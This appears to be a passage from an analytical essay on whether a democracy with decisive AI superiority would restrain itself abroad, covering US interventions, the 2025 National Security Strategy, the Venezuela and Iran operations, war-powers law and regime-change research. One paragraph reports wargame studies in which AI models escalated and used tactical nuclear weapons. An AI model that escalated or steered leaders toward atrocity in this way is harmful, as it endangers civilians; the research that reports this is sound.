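The rate roughly doubled once the Soviet Union stopped being a threat. The increase came before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, so the attacks cannot have caused it. Toft told Tufts Now that displays of force outnumber uses of force over American history as a whole, but that uses have become more common than displays in recent years.

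The size of the increase depends heavily on what researchers count. Toft (2018), in *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?*, counted 46 interventions from 1948 to 1991 and 188 from 1992 to 2017, which would mean the annual rate rose almost sevenfold. An early version of the new dataset, described in the Center for Strategic Studies' *MIP Research*, had more than 500 interventions in total. The published dataset has far fewer interventions after 1989 than Toft counted after 1991. Every version shows a rise, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

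Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, checked whether the rise could be a continuation of earlier trends. Using a statistical model that accounts for previous interventions and other likely causes, they found that interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. But much else changed when the Cold War ended. Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars, and the United Nations Security Council began to authorise operations that a Soviet veto would once have blocked. Because the model covers only one country through one transition, it cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of losing a rival.

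### What the counts cannot show

No autocracy has been the world's only great power in modern times, so neither dataset can show how one would behave in that position. Weaker autocracies provide some evidence. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan to keep or install obedient governments. Russia, with a fraction of American power, annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. These cases suggest that a democracy would act better than an autocracy, but they don't show that it would act well.

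The totals also count very different acts equally. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States reversed Iraq's annexation of Kuwait with the Security Council's approval. In 1995 American bombing helped end the war in Bosnia, weeks after Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and when no attack was imminent. Of the three, only the invasion of Iraq is clearly a breach of restraint.

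According to a passage quoted in The American Prospect's *How does unipolarity effect the likelihood of war?*, bargaining theory implies that a stronger hegemon should not fight more wars. If everyone can see how strong it has become, weaker states will concede more. A state with decisive AI superiority might therefore get everything it wanted without fighting. Kushi and Toft's method would count its open threats, but not the concessions that governments made before anyone threatened them. A peaceful record could mean that the leading state was restrained, or that other states were afraid to refuse it.

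### Self-restraint or freedom to fight

John Ikenberry gives the most favourable account of American power. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that comes out of a great war far ahead of the others can choose "strategic restraint" by tying itself to alliances and institutions in which weaker states have a voice. The weaker states cooperate in return, so the leading state rarely needs to coerce them. He thinks the United States did this after 1945 and again after the Cold War.

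Much of the record fits the view that the United States used its superiority benignly. It annexed no territory in the decades after 1991. It left its large naval base at Subic Bay when the Philippine Senate refused to extend the lease. In 2003, Turkey's parliament voted not to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the troops took another route. Sixteen more countries chose to join NATO, the American-led alliance. The United States also supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. China's economy grew from about a sixteenth of the size of America's in 1991 to well over half, which a state seeking permanent dominance would have tried to prevent.

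The realist scholars of international relations John Mearsheimer, Stephen Walt and Barry Posen describe the same years as a failed attempt at "liberal hegemony". In *The Great Delusion* (2018), Mearsheimer argues that liberals believe all people have the same rights, so abuses anywhere give them a reason to act. A liberal state can risk following this impulse only when it has no powerful rival. Walt blames a foreign-policy establishment whose members seldom suffered for their mistakes. Posen argues that the United States had far more power than it needed to be safe, and Defense Priorities (2025) uses his idea to explain why the country took on new commitments instead of withdrawing.

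Toft and Kushi (2023), in *The Roots of Washington's Addiction to Military Force*, find in their data that adversaries started a much smaller share of America's armed disputes after the Cold War, yet America intervened more. They suggest that fear of nuclear war with the Soviet Union had previously held it back.

The realists better explain the timing of the interventions and the invasion of Iraq, which went ahead over the objections of France, Germany and most of the Security Council. If institutions bound the United States, they should have prevented that invasion. Ikenberry himself criticised that turn in American policy as imperial. But the realists have trouble explaining Rwanda, where the United States had no rival to fear in 1994 and did nothing to stop a genocide. Its long friendships with the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Egypt also don't fit the description of a crusading liberal state.

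The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe how the United States treated different countries. Ikenberry's best examples are allies. All four wars on Monteiro's list were against minor powers, and the United States has not gone to war with any state he classes as able to deter it. William Wohlforth, whose view Monteiro disputes, predicted in 1999 that no major power would risk fighting the United States, and so far none has. But if a democracy gained a decisive strategic advantage, every other country would become a minor power in Monteiro's sense. Some would still be allies, but their protection would depend on the leading state continuing to value them.

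Ikenberry argues that a leading state accepts limits on its power partly because it knows its advantage will fade and wants an order that will still serve it afterwards. A government that expected its AI superiority to be permanent would not have this reason to accept limits.

### The 2025 National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) rejects liberal hegemony in terms much like the realists'. It blames earlier leaders for believing that "permanent American domination of the entire world" was good for the country. It sets a high bar for intervention but concedes that a country with so many interests cannot avoid it altogether. Under the strategy, the United States will seek good relations with other nations without imposing democracy on them. In the Middle East, the United States will stop "hectoring" the Gulf monarchies and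 applaud reform only where it "emerges organically". In Africa, it will seek trade and investment instead of spreading liberal ideology.

These passages come close to promising restraint, but other parts of the document contradict much of that. A "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas, requires the United States to be "preeminent" throughout the Western Hemisphere. Under this policy, the United States will stop outside competitors from owning strategically vital assets there and make aid depend on governments winding down hostile outside influence. In the countries over which it has most leverage, it will insist on contracts awarded to American companies without competition. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings calls this essentially neo-imperialist.

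European democracies also get less respect for their independence than the Gulf monarchies do. The strategy calls for "cultivating resistance" inside European nations to their present course, and welcomes the growth of "patriotic European parties". The White House presents this as a defence of free speech against governments that suppress opposition, but it accepts the Gulf's hereditary rulers as they are.

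The White House also regrets the openness that Ikenberry admires. It lists opening American markets to China among the mistakes of earlier governments, because China "got rich and powerful". A government that wants to avoid repeating that mistake is more likely to hoard its technology, as Davidson's route to economic dominance requires. But in the same strategy, the White House also wants American AI to spread abroad and set the world's standards.

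### Venezuela, Iran and other targets

On 3 January 2026, a month after the White House published the strategy, American forces bombed air defences in northern Venezuela and seized the president, Nicolás Maduro, who now faces drug charges in New York. About 80 people died. James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), finds the strategy largely coherent if one ignores its claim to favour non-intervention, and thinks the United States began to implement it by seizing Maduro.

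Maduro was a dictator who had clearly lost the 2024 election to Edmundo González, according to the vote tallies his opponents collected. A state that wanted to spread democracy could have insisted that González take office. The Trump administration instead dealt with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became acting president with most of the old government in place. The administration took control of her government's finances and foreign policy. It has since collected more than $13 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil, and it uses the release of the money to keep her cooperative.

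Some Venezuelans are freer as a result. The government had released more than 600 political prisoners by March, and it began talks with the opposition in August. But Rey Maté's *Sin elecciones a la vista* (2026) reported in September that no election was in sight because Washington did not think the country was ready. Secretary of State Marco Rubio hopes for a vote "ideally" in 2027, after four reforms, but gives no guarantee, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Eyes Venezuela Election in 2027* (2026). Mendoza's *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela* (2026) reports that Trump said on 9 November that the United States was "totally in charge" of Venezuela and that elections would happen at some point.

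The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations over the nuclear programme, it joined Israel in hundreds of air strikes on Iran, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American officials variously said the aim was to prevent an Iranian bomb, to change the regime, or to respond to the regime's massacre of thousands of protesters. The regime survived and made Khamenei's son supreme leader. Iran then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil, and caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The United States narrowed its aims to reopening the strait and resuming nuclear talks. A ceasefire collapsed in July. By November, the war had cost the United States about $48 billion.

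So far as it was meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb later, this was a preventive war. The United States had rejected preventive war in 1950 against a far more dangerous opponent. The difference fits the view that the United States held back during the early Cold War more because of the danger than on principle. The fuel crisis also shows that a minor power can do great harm to a much stronger enemy.

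Other uses of force have attracted less attention. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree*, keeps a running count of the people killed in American attacks on boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Osman (2026), in *Trump Is Already Outpacing His First-Term Record Number of Airstrikes on Somalia*, reports that by July 2026 Trump was on course to exceed that record and that his administration had cut humanitarian aid to the country. TRENDS's *Rethinking the 2025 White House National Security Strategy* counts the strikes on Islamic State in Nigeria at Christmas 2025 as a breach of the promise not to interfere. This is a weaker example because Nigeria's government cooperated. Turse (2026), in *Trump’s Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, put the total at more than 20 interventions, armed conflicts and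 wars by March 2026. He may not define an intervention as Kushi and Toft do, so his figure cannot simply be used to extend theirs.

Trump has threatened still more countries. Shortly before returning to office in January 2025, he declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. In the week after the raid on Caracas, he issued warnings to several governments. *Where Trump has threatened to strike next* (Noury, 2026) covers Mexico, Colombia and Greenland, among others. Later that month he said he would not take Greenland by force, but Denmark's alliance with the United States had not stopped him from threatening its territory.

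### Neither restraint nor democracy

The United States removed Venezuela's ruler, kept his system of government and took charge of the country's oil money. So far it has neither shown restraint there nor spread democracy. A democracy with no wish to impose its values on other countries may therefore still fail to respect their independence.

An advocate of a democratic lead could reply that Trump is an unusual president, and that one administration is weak evidence about democracies in general. This is partly right, since another president might have insisted on an early election in Caracas. But interventions had already become more frequent under presidents of both parties by 2019, when Kushi and Toft's data end.

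The events of 2025 and 2026 also fit poorly with the realists' arguments. If liberal ideals drove American interventions, the interventions should have become rarer once a government gave those ideals up. They did not, which suggests that Mearsheimer put too much weight on liberalism and that having the power to intervene easily matters more. Toft and Kushi expected in 2023 that China's rise would make the United States more cautious. China is now far stronger than it was in the 1990s, yet the United States has attacked two of China's partners within a year. China did not fight for either of them, so the prediction may still hold where a war with China is a real possibility. If so, a rival's power protects only the countries that the rival is willing to defend, and the complete superiority that some advocates want for democracies would remove even that protection.

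### Britain in the nineteenth century

Britain was the leading industrial and naval power for most of the nineteenth century, and one of the most liberal states in Europe. It had an elected parliament, a free press and independent courts. It was not yet a democracy by modern standards, because even after the 1884 reform about four in ten men and all women could not vote in national elections.

Britain's navy spent decades suppressing the Atlantic slave trade and freed about 150,000 people from slave ships. But Britain also fought two wars to force China to accept its terms of trade, including trade in opium, and by 1914 it ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people. John Gallagher and Ronald Robinson argued in *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953) that Britain preferred to control weaker countries through trade and pressure, and annexed them mainly when that failed. American control of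 Venezuela's oil revenue is closer to this pattern than to restraint or the spread of democracy.

Like the United States after 1991, Britain was more careful with countries that could hit back, and more generous to people it considered its own kind. It let Canadians govern themselves from the middle of the nineteenth century but kept Indians under officials it appointed. Its free institutions allowed people to object, and in March 1857 the House of Commons censured the government over the second war with China. Palmerston, the prime minister, called an election on the issue and won. Richard Cobden, who had moved the censure, lost his seat.

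## What restrains democracies abroad, and whether AI would weaken it

Palmerston's victory in the 1857 election shows that free institutions restrain a government only when the people who control them want restraint. In a modern democracy those people include voters, legislators, judges and soldiers, and allied governments can sometimes apply pressure from outside. Most of these groups exert restraint by withholding something the government needs, such as votes, money, labour or bases, so AI could weaken their influence by making the government need them less.

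### Voters who pay for the war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens whose consent was necessary for a war would hesitate to give it, because they would have to fight the war, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch could go to war for trivial reasons, since he would keep his banquets and palaces whatever happened. The argument does not require citizens to care about foreigners. Put roughly, they support a war when

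V > M + L

where V is the value they expect from winning, M is what the war costs them in money, and L is the value they place on the lives of their own soldiers. Foreign deaths do not appear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hypothesis that the leading power in an AI race could eventually neutralise any adversary at little or no cost to itself. M and L would then be close to zero, and voters who reasoned as Kant expected would support any war that brought them some benefit.

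There is good evidence that personal risk affects opinions about war. In December 1969 the US government began using a lottery of birth dates to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) found that men whose dates made them likely to be drafted turned against the war more than men with safe dates. Since the dates were drawn at random, the risk probably caused the difference.

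The political scientist John Mueller found in the 1970s that American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If every war followed this pattern, cutting casualties from 10,000 to ten would raise support by about 45 points.

The war with Iran was unpopular even though it had killed few American soldiers. By May 2026 it had killed 13 American service members and injured 404, according to News From The States. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a poll from the middle of that month in which 64% of registered voters thought Trump had been wrong to go to war. One reason may be that the war pushed up food and fuel prices. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers*, mentions these prices in explaining why some Republicans were distancing themselves from the war. Voters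 can therefore turn against a war that kills few of their soldiers if the enemy can hurt them in other ways. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could probably have kept the Strait of Hormuz open, which would have given its voters less reason to oppose the war.

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley goes further than Kant's critics usually do, arguing that voters themselves may become more aggressive when a military depends on expensive equipment instead of conscripts. Richer taxpayers pay for most of the equipment, so the average voter gets military power at a discount and will support more of it, along with riskier wars. An automated army would be the extreme case, particularly if a few very profitable AI companies paid much of the tax.

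Drones have already removed much of the risk to soldiers. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without endangering a pilot. When the Pew Research Center asked about such strikes in 2014, 52% of Americans approved, but opponents outnumbered supporters in 39 of the 44 countries surveyed. In experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. Drones reduce the risk less when they replace piloted aircraft, because air power had already made some wars nearly safe for the stronger side. NATO, for example, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 and lost nobody in combat.

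### Peace among democracies

Kant's argument about the burdens of war implies that democracies should be reluctant to fight anyone. But they have often fought autocracies, even though they have very rarely fought wars against one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace.

Some scholars suspect that something other than democracy explains the peace between democracies. Before 1945 there were few democracies, and during the Cold War most of them were allied against the Soviet Union. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of states to explain the pattern away. Nobody has identified such a cause, though the result does not show which feature of democracy keeps the peace.

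Michael Doyle, who revived Kant's argument in 1983, thought that shared norms do much to keep liberal states from fighting each other. Liberal states presume that other liberal governments have their citizens' consent and so deserve respect. They presume the opposite about autocracies, which can make liberal states suspicious, impatient to reform others and quick to give up on negotiation. These norms may therefore make autocracies less safe.

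In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested whether people in democracies are less willing to attack another democracy. British and American adults read about a country that would have its first nuclear weapon within six months, and were asked whether they would support bombing its nuclear sites. Whether the country was a democracy was varied at random, along with other details. In Britain, 34% supported the attack if the country was an autocracy and 21% if it was a democracy. In the United States, the figures were 53% and 42%. People who read about a democracy found it less threatening and thought attacking it would be more immoral, but they expected about the same losses and chance of success.

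The attack in this experiment was preventive, the kind a restrained democracy would not launch. A slight majority of Americans supported it against an autocracy, and two in five supported it against a democracy. The norm is real, but a president could still build on the support of a large minority.

Researchers disagree about how specific the effect is to democratic publics. *How Democratic Is the Democratic Peace?* reports it in Brazil but not in China, once the experimenters accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the war. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* reports that Chinese people are just as reluctant as Westerners to attack democracies. If so, democracy's advantage is that it gives this reluctance some influence over policy. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy suggest that the effect arises because the word "democracy" leads Americans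 to imagine a mostly white country. They found the effect mainly among the more ethnocentric respondents.

AI would probably weaken the norms shared among democracies less than it would weaken the other restraints, because those norms don't depend on the losses a war would bring, as Canada's long safety from American invasion suggests. But they protect only people in democracies, who are a minority of humanity. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72% of people lived under autocracies in 2024. That figure counts India as an autocracy, though many others call it the world's largest democracy.

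A leading state could also change its mind about which countries count as democracies. Ido Oren, in *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace* (1995), recounts that Woodrow Wilson admired imperial Germany's system of government as a young scholar. Calling Germany an autocracy became common in the United States as the two countries became rivals. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States accused European governments of suppressing their opponents, and a similar reclassification might begin with such accusations.

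### How much foreign lives count

A public that tolerates a war may still object to how its government fights. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strongly Americans object to using nuclear weapons. Respondents read a hypothetical scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, which the United States could attack with conventional or nuclear missiles. Either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. This rose to 39% when the conventional attack's chance fell to 70%, and to 51% when it fell to 45%. The increase suggests that many respondents did not consider nuclear weapons unthinkable.

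Sagan and Valentino then raised the number of civilian deaths. Their 2015 survey, published in 2017, asked respondents to imagine that Iran had started a war and that the United States was considering an invasion that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city in the hope that Iran's government would surrender. Each respondent read one of three versions of the bombing, which War on the Rocks describes.

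| Bombing option | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it to invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |

*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* gives the first two percentages. Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president chose the bombing, and 60% approved of killing two million. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that most supporters of a nuclear attack thought Iranians were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. This resembles Mill's view that a people must win its own freedom, but it is more brutal. It would be even less fair to people whose rulers had automated the police, because they would find it harder to overthrow them.

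Americans are not unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed four democracies for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022) and found that Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the British were consistently the least willing, and the French and Americans were about equally willing. In every country, support for using nuclear weapons rose when they worked better than conventional ones and fell when more civilians would die.

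Respondents were reacting to imaginary news stories that told them what each option would achieve, and their answers had no consequences for them. Real voters would see photographs of the dead and hear arguments from both sides. Still, democracies at war have behaved in ways that fit the answers. Alexander Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), studied wars between states since 1816 and found that democracies were no more likely than autocracies to spare civilians. They were more likely to target civilians in long wars of attrition, because leaders who answer to voters are under pressure to win quickly and save their own soldiers. Britain blockaded Germany's food supply during the First World War, and American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

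If democracies kill civilians out of desperation and fear for their soldiers' lives, AI could make such killing rarer. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment in late 2024, in which 2,957 American adults read versions of the Iranian story that varied how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued. When the story gave no figure, about 14% preferred a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 soldiers were expected to die, 50% did. For an attack that would kill two million, support rose from 15% to 36%. If a government's machines did the fighting, it would have far fewer soldiers to save, so its voters would have less reason to support killing civilians.

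But even 100 expected deaths were enough for more than 20% to choose a nuclear attack. Support also depended on which options people saw. Among those first offered only the attack that would kill two million, 28% chose it. When the researchers added an attack that would kill 100,000, 40% chose one of the two, and many described the smaller attack as better or easier to defend. An AI system that drafts a president's options could have the same effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

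### Legislatures and courts

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires American presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The war with Iran has tested this law severely. Jalonick, Mascaro and Groves (2026) report that on 5 March the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 against a resolution to stop the war. When the 60 days ran out on 1 May, Trump argued that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although the US Navy was still blockading Iran.

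In June both chambers voted to end American military action against Iran. The Senate voted 50 to 48 (Prothom Alo, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). Trump had vetoed similar resolutions about Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. The June vote did not end the war. The law allows Congress to order a withdrawal without the president's signature, but many lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that provision unconstitutional. On 24 September another resolution failed in the Senate by 49 to 50 (Hurowitz 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*), and an Iranian American group asked a federal court to declare the war illegal.

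Voters then gave the Democrats control of both chambers, but *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) explains that they will not have nearly enough votes to override a veto. Their best chance is to attach limits to legislation that Trump needs. Congress has this leverage because it controls spending, and it would have less in a cheaper war. Nine months of war have also given Congress and the voters time to react, whereas a state with overwhelming AI might finish a war before the first 48-hour report was due.

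Congress did not define "hostilities" in the law, a weakness that bears even more directly on AI. Presidents have argued that the word covers only fighting that endangers Americans. Barack Obama's administration used a version of this argument to continue bombing Libya after 60 days in 2011, based partly on the absence of American ground troops and the limited risk to American forces. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* describes a bolder version from November 2025, when the 60-day limit was approaching for the attacks on suspected drug boats. The attacks continued after an official said that the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the attacks. Euronews (2025) also reported this argument.

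If this interpretation prevails, the limit will apply least to the most one-sided wars. A president could bomb a defenceless country for years without Congress's permission, provided that the attacks put only machines, not Americans, at risk. Just Security disputes the interpretation, noting that presidents of both parties have reported missile and air strikes as hostilities even when Americans were in little danger. Congress could settle the matter by defining "hostilities" to include attacks that endanger only foreigners, though the president could veto that bill too.

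Courts have done less to stop wars. American judges usually decline to decide whether a war is legal, either because they regard it as a question for the elected branches or because the people suing have no standing. They have been more willing to rule on detention. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, more than six years after the first of them arrived. When drones have killed foreigners, relatives abroad who sued have rarely succeeded.

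### Soldiers who refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones. On 16 March 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He saved about ten people and reported the massacre. Refusal was a weak protection because most of the soldiers present neither refused nor reported anything, but one man willing to act was enough to save some of the villagers.

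Senior officers can refuse as well. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell the president if an order to launch nuclear weapons was illegal and offer lawful alternatives.

Refusing an order is harder once government lawyers have approved it. The Justice Department told The Intercept (2025) that the orders to attack the boats were lawful and that personnel could not be prosecuted for following them. Outside experts on the laws of war called the attacks extrajudicial killings. An officer who agreed with the experts would risk a court-martial by refusing, while colleagues who obeyed would have official assurance that they would not be prosecuted. The same office of lawyers also approved the raid on Venezuela, and Just Security notes that the office's advice is considered binding throughout the executive branch.

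Automation would reduce the number of people who could refuse unlawful orders. Engineers could build refusal into military AI, which might make it more reliable than the frightened soldiers at My Lai, who went along with their friends and commanders. But somebody would still have to decide which orders were unlawful. A system that treated government lawyers' opinions as the law would have carried out the attacks on the boats, because those lawyers had approved them.

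Research on current models offers little reason to rely on their caution. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight AI models through a simulated dispute over Greenland. Framing the scenario as an opportunity for coercion raised the rate of escalatory actions from 10.7% to 28.6%. Every model became more escalatory, but the increase was very small for Claude Opus 4.7 and much larger for Kimi, so developers' choices seem to matter. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and in nearly all of them at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. The models were responding to text scenarios and could not kill anyone, but a government that used similar systems as advisers would have no obvious reason to expect any of them to oppose an atrocity as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai.

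### Allies who can say no

Allies have sometimes restrained democracies more effectively than voters have. In 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The pound came under heavy pressure, and the United States refused to support it until Britain agreed to withdraw. The invasion collapsed. Stronger states are harder to restrain. After Truman suggested in November 1950 that the United States might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to object. Truman reassured Attlee but would not give Britain a veto.

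Allies' influence depends on what the stronger state needs from them. The United States needed British bases for its bombers in the 1940s, and it now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories for its AI. The allies could threaten to cut off these supplies if the United States abused its lead, although doing so would also harm them. A decisive advantage would presumably include the ability to replace whatever the allies supplied. Their objections would then matter least when American power was greatest, unless they had already secured a share of control.

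### What players do in an AI race

Nobody has observed a government with a decisive lead in AI, but people have role-played such governments. The longest-running exercise is Intelligence Rising, in which teams represent the United States, China and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three facilitators' experience of 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

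The facilitators report little about whether winners were benign or abusive, because often no single team won. Several teams tended to reach transformative AI at about the same time. Before that, players generally divided into national blocs, and theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events. The losing side often used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players found it difficult to agree to slow down, and when they did agree, they often deceived one another afterward.

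The experience made the facilitators much more worried that fear about AI could cause a war between the great powers. They also came to see guaranteed autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical to a good outcome, and grew more accepting of a Chinese victory if an agreement protected Western states. These conclusions come from the facilitators' recollections, and players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war. The games are better evidence about the fears that a race creates than about how a real winner would behave.

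*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses the same danger. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. The article acknowledges reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, but suggests that a government might risk nuclear war if it could see its rival's systems going through an intelligence explosion. The eventual winner's restraint could prevent such a war only if the other side had expected it beforehand.

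### Could cheap superiority make a democracy kinder?

Relying on machines can make it easier for a democracy to start a fight, but it might also make the democracy gentler and more willing to back down. A state that could stop every missile and drone would not need to kill anyone in self-defence, and it could safely ignore provocations. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory attack shortly before it was due. He said it would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In the crisis games Erik Lin-Greenberg describes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players who lost a drone escalated less than players who lost a piloted aircraft.

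Superiority could remove fear as a motive for war. Americans who argued for preventive war between 1945 and 1954 feared the Soviet Union, and a state that no rival could threaten would have no such reason to attack. After 1991, however, the United States became much safer but intervened more often. A dominant state might also fear losing its position, and treat a foreign laboratory's progress as a threat long before it became one.

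AI superiority would make generosity cheaper, but past generosity has not depended only on cost. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, largely because it feared the spread of communism. After the Soviet threat disappeared, American foreign aid fell from about 0.2% of national income in 1990 to about 0.1% in 2000, although the country had become richer and needed to spend less on defence. In 2003, when the United States had no superpower rival, George W. Bush started a programme against HIV that has since saved an estimated 25 million lives. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid and disrupted that programme. The United States could easily have afforded to continue the programme, which cost about a thousandth of the federal budget.

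## How often outside powers have succeeded in spreading democracy

Mill predicted that a people would soon lose any liberty that foreigners gave it. Advocates who want a leading democracy to spread democracy need him to be wrong, at least in most cases. Governments have tested his prediction often. By one count, they removed foreign leaders 107 times between 1816 and 2003, but force has usually failed to produce democracy. Some governments have instead used aid, or offers of membership in rich countries' organisations, to try to persuade rulers to hold free elections. This has worked better, mainly in countries where many people already wanted what was on offer.

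### What follows an imposed regime change

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) studied seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state forced out another's leader but left the country formally independent. On average, the targets became little more democratic than similar countries that had kept their governments, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies, meaning ones secure enough to last. Democratic interveners did no better than autocratic ones, according to International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, and the United States did no better than other democracies. This is a serious problem for the comparative version of the democratic lead argument, to the extent that it relies on a democracy's ability to make other countries free.

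The averages combine methods that had very different results. Interveners who removed a ruler and left the rest of the regime in place were the least likely to bring about democracy. The shah of Iran and Augusto Pinochet of Chile both gained power through coups that the United States backed, and neither wanted to risk losing it in a free election. Interveners who organised elections and built new institutions did better, but only where the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic or religious divisions and had some experience of representative government. Interveners also succeeded when they restored an earlier democracy, as the Allies did in France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945. Those countries had been democracies until Germany invaded, so they are poor evidence that outsiders can create a democracy where none existed.

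Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, blame the failure to spread democracy on the interveners' motives. In their theory, a leader stays in office by satisfying a group of supporters called the winning coalition, which includes millions of voters in a democracy but may include only a few thousand officers, officials and relatives in a dictatorship. A democratic leader who intervenes abroad has to bring home something voters value, such as military bases, cheap oil or help against terrorists. A foreign dictator can provide it even if his own people hate the idea, because he can compensate the few people he depends on.

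Bueno de Mesquita and Downs compared military interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations, and found that the interventions brought little improvement in democracy and often a decline. An intervener that wants a concession can get it far more cheaply from a dictator than from an elected president. Suppose the concession would leave every citizen of the target country $100 worse off. A dictator with 5,000 essential supporters could compensate them with $500,000, but a president who needed five million votes would have to find $500 million.

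In a 2004 essay, the two had counted more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the Second World War and found that only one, in Colombia after 1989, was followed within ten years by a stable democracy with firm limits on the executive. That count seems too harsh, because Panama has chosen its presidents in competitive elections since 1994. In *Article Review 26*, Peceny (2014) points out that several democracies in Monten and Downes's data made real efforts to build democratic institutions, although the theory implies that they should have preferred friendly dictators.

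Imposed regime change also makes civil war more likely. In *Catastrophic Success* (2023), Alexander Downes studies regime changes around the world over two centuries. His summary of the results (Downes 2022) reports that an imposed regime change more than doubles the chance of a civil war in the next ten years. The chance more than triples if the intervener installs a new leader without building institutions. The increase is smaller if the intervener also builds institutions, and there is no increase if it restores the previous ruler.

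Downes gives two reasons. First, the defeated army may scatter with its weapons after an invasion, as happened in Iraq in 2003, and supply the men for an insurgency. Second, the new leader has to please both the foreign government that installed him and his own people, who usually want different things. He risks a revolt if he obeys the foreign government and a quarrel with that government if he sides with his people. In *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, Downes and O'Rourke find that opponents later remove nearly half of all imposed leaders by force. In an earlier article, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), they found that imposed regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them. Interveners who give up on democracy to get an obedient government therefore often fail to get one.

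### Covert operations in the Cold War

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) used declassified records to list every American attempt at regime change between 1947 and 1989. She found six open attempts and 64 covert ones. Of the covert operations, 44 supported authoritarian forces, and at least six tried to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Only one in eight covert operations aimed to turn an autocracy into a democracy.

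| Covert method | Attempts | US-backed side took or kept power |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Military coup | 13 | 9 |
| Secret help in an election | 16 | about 12 |

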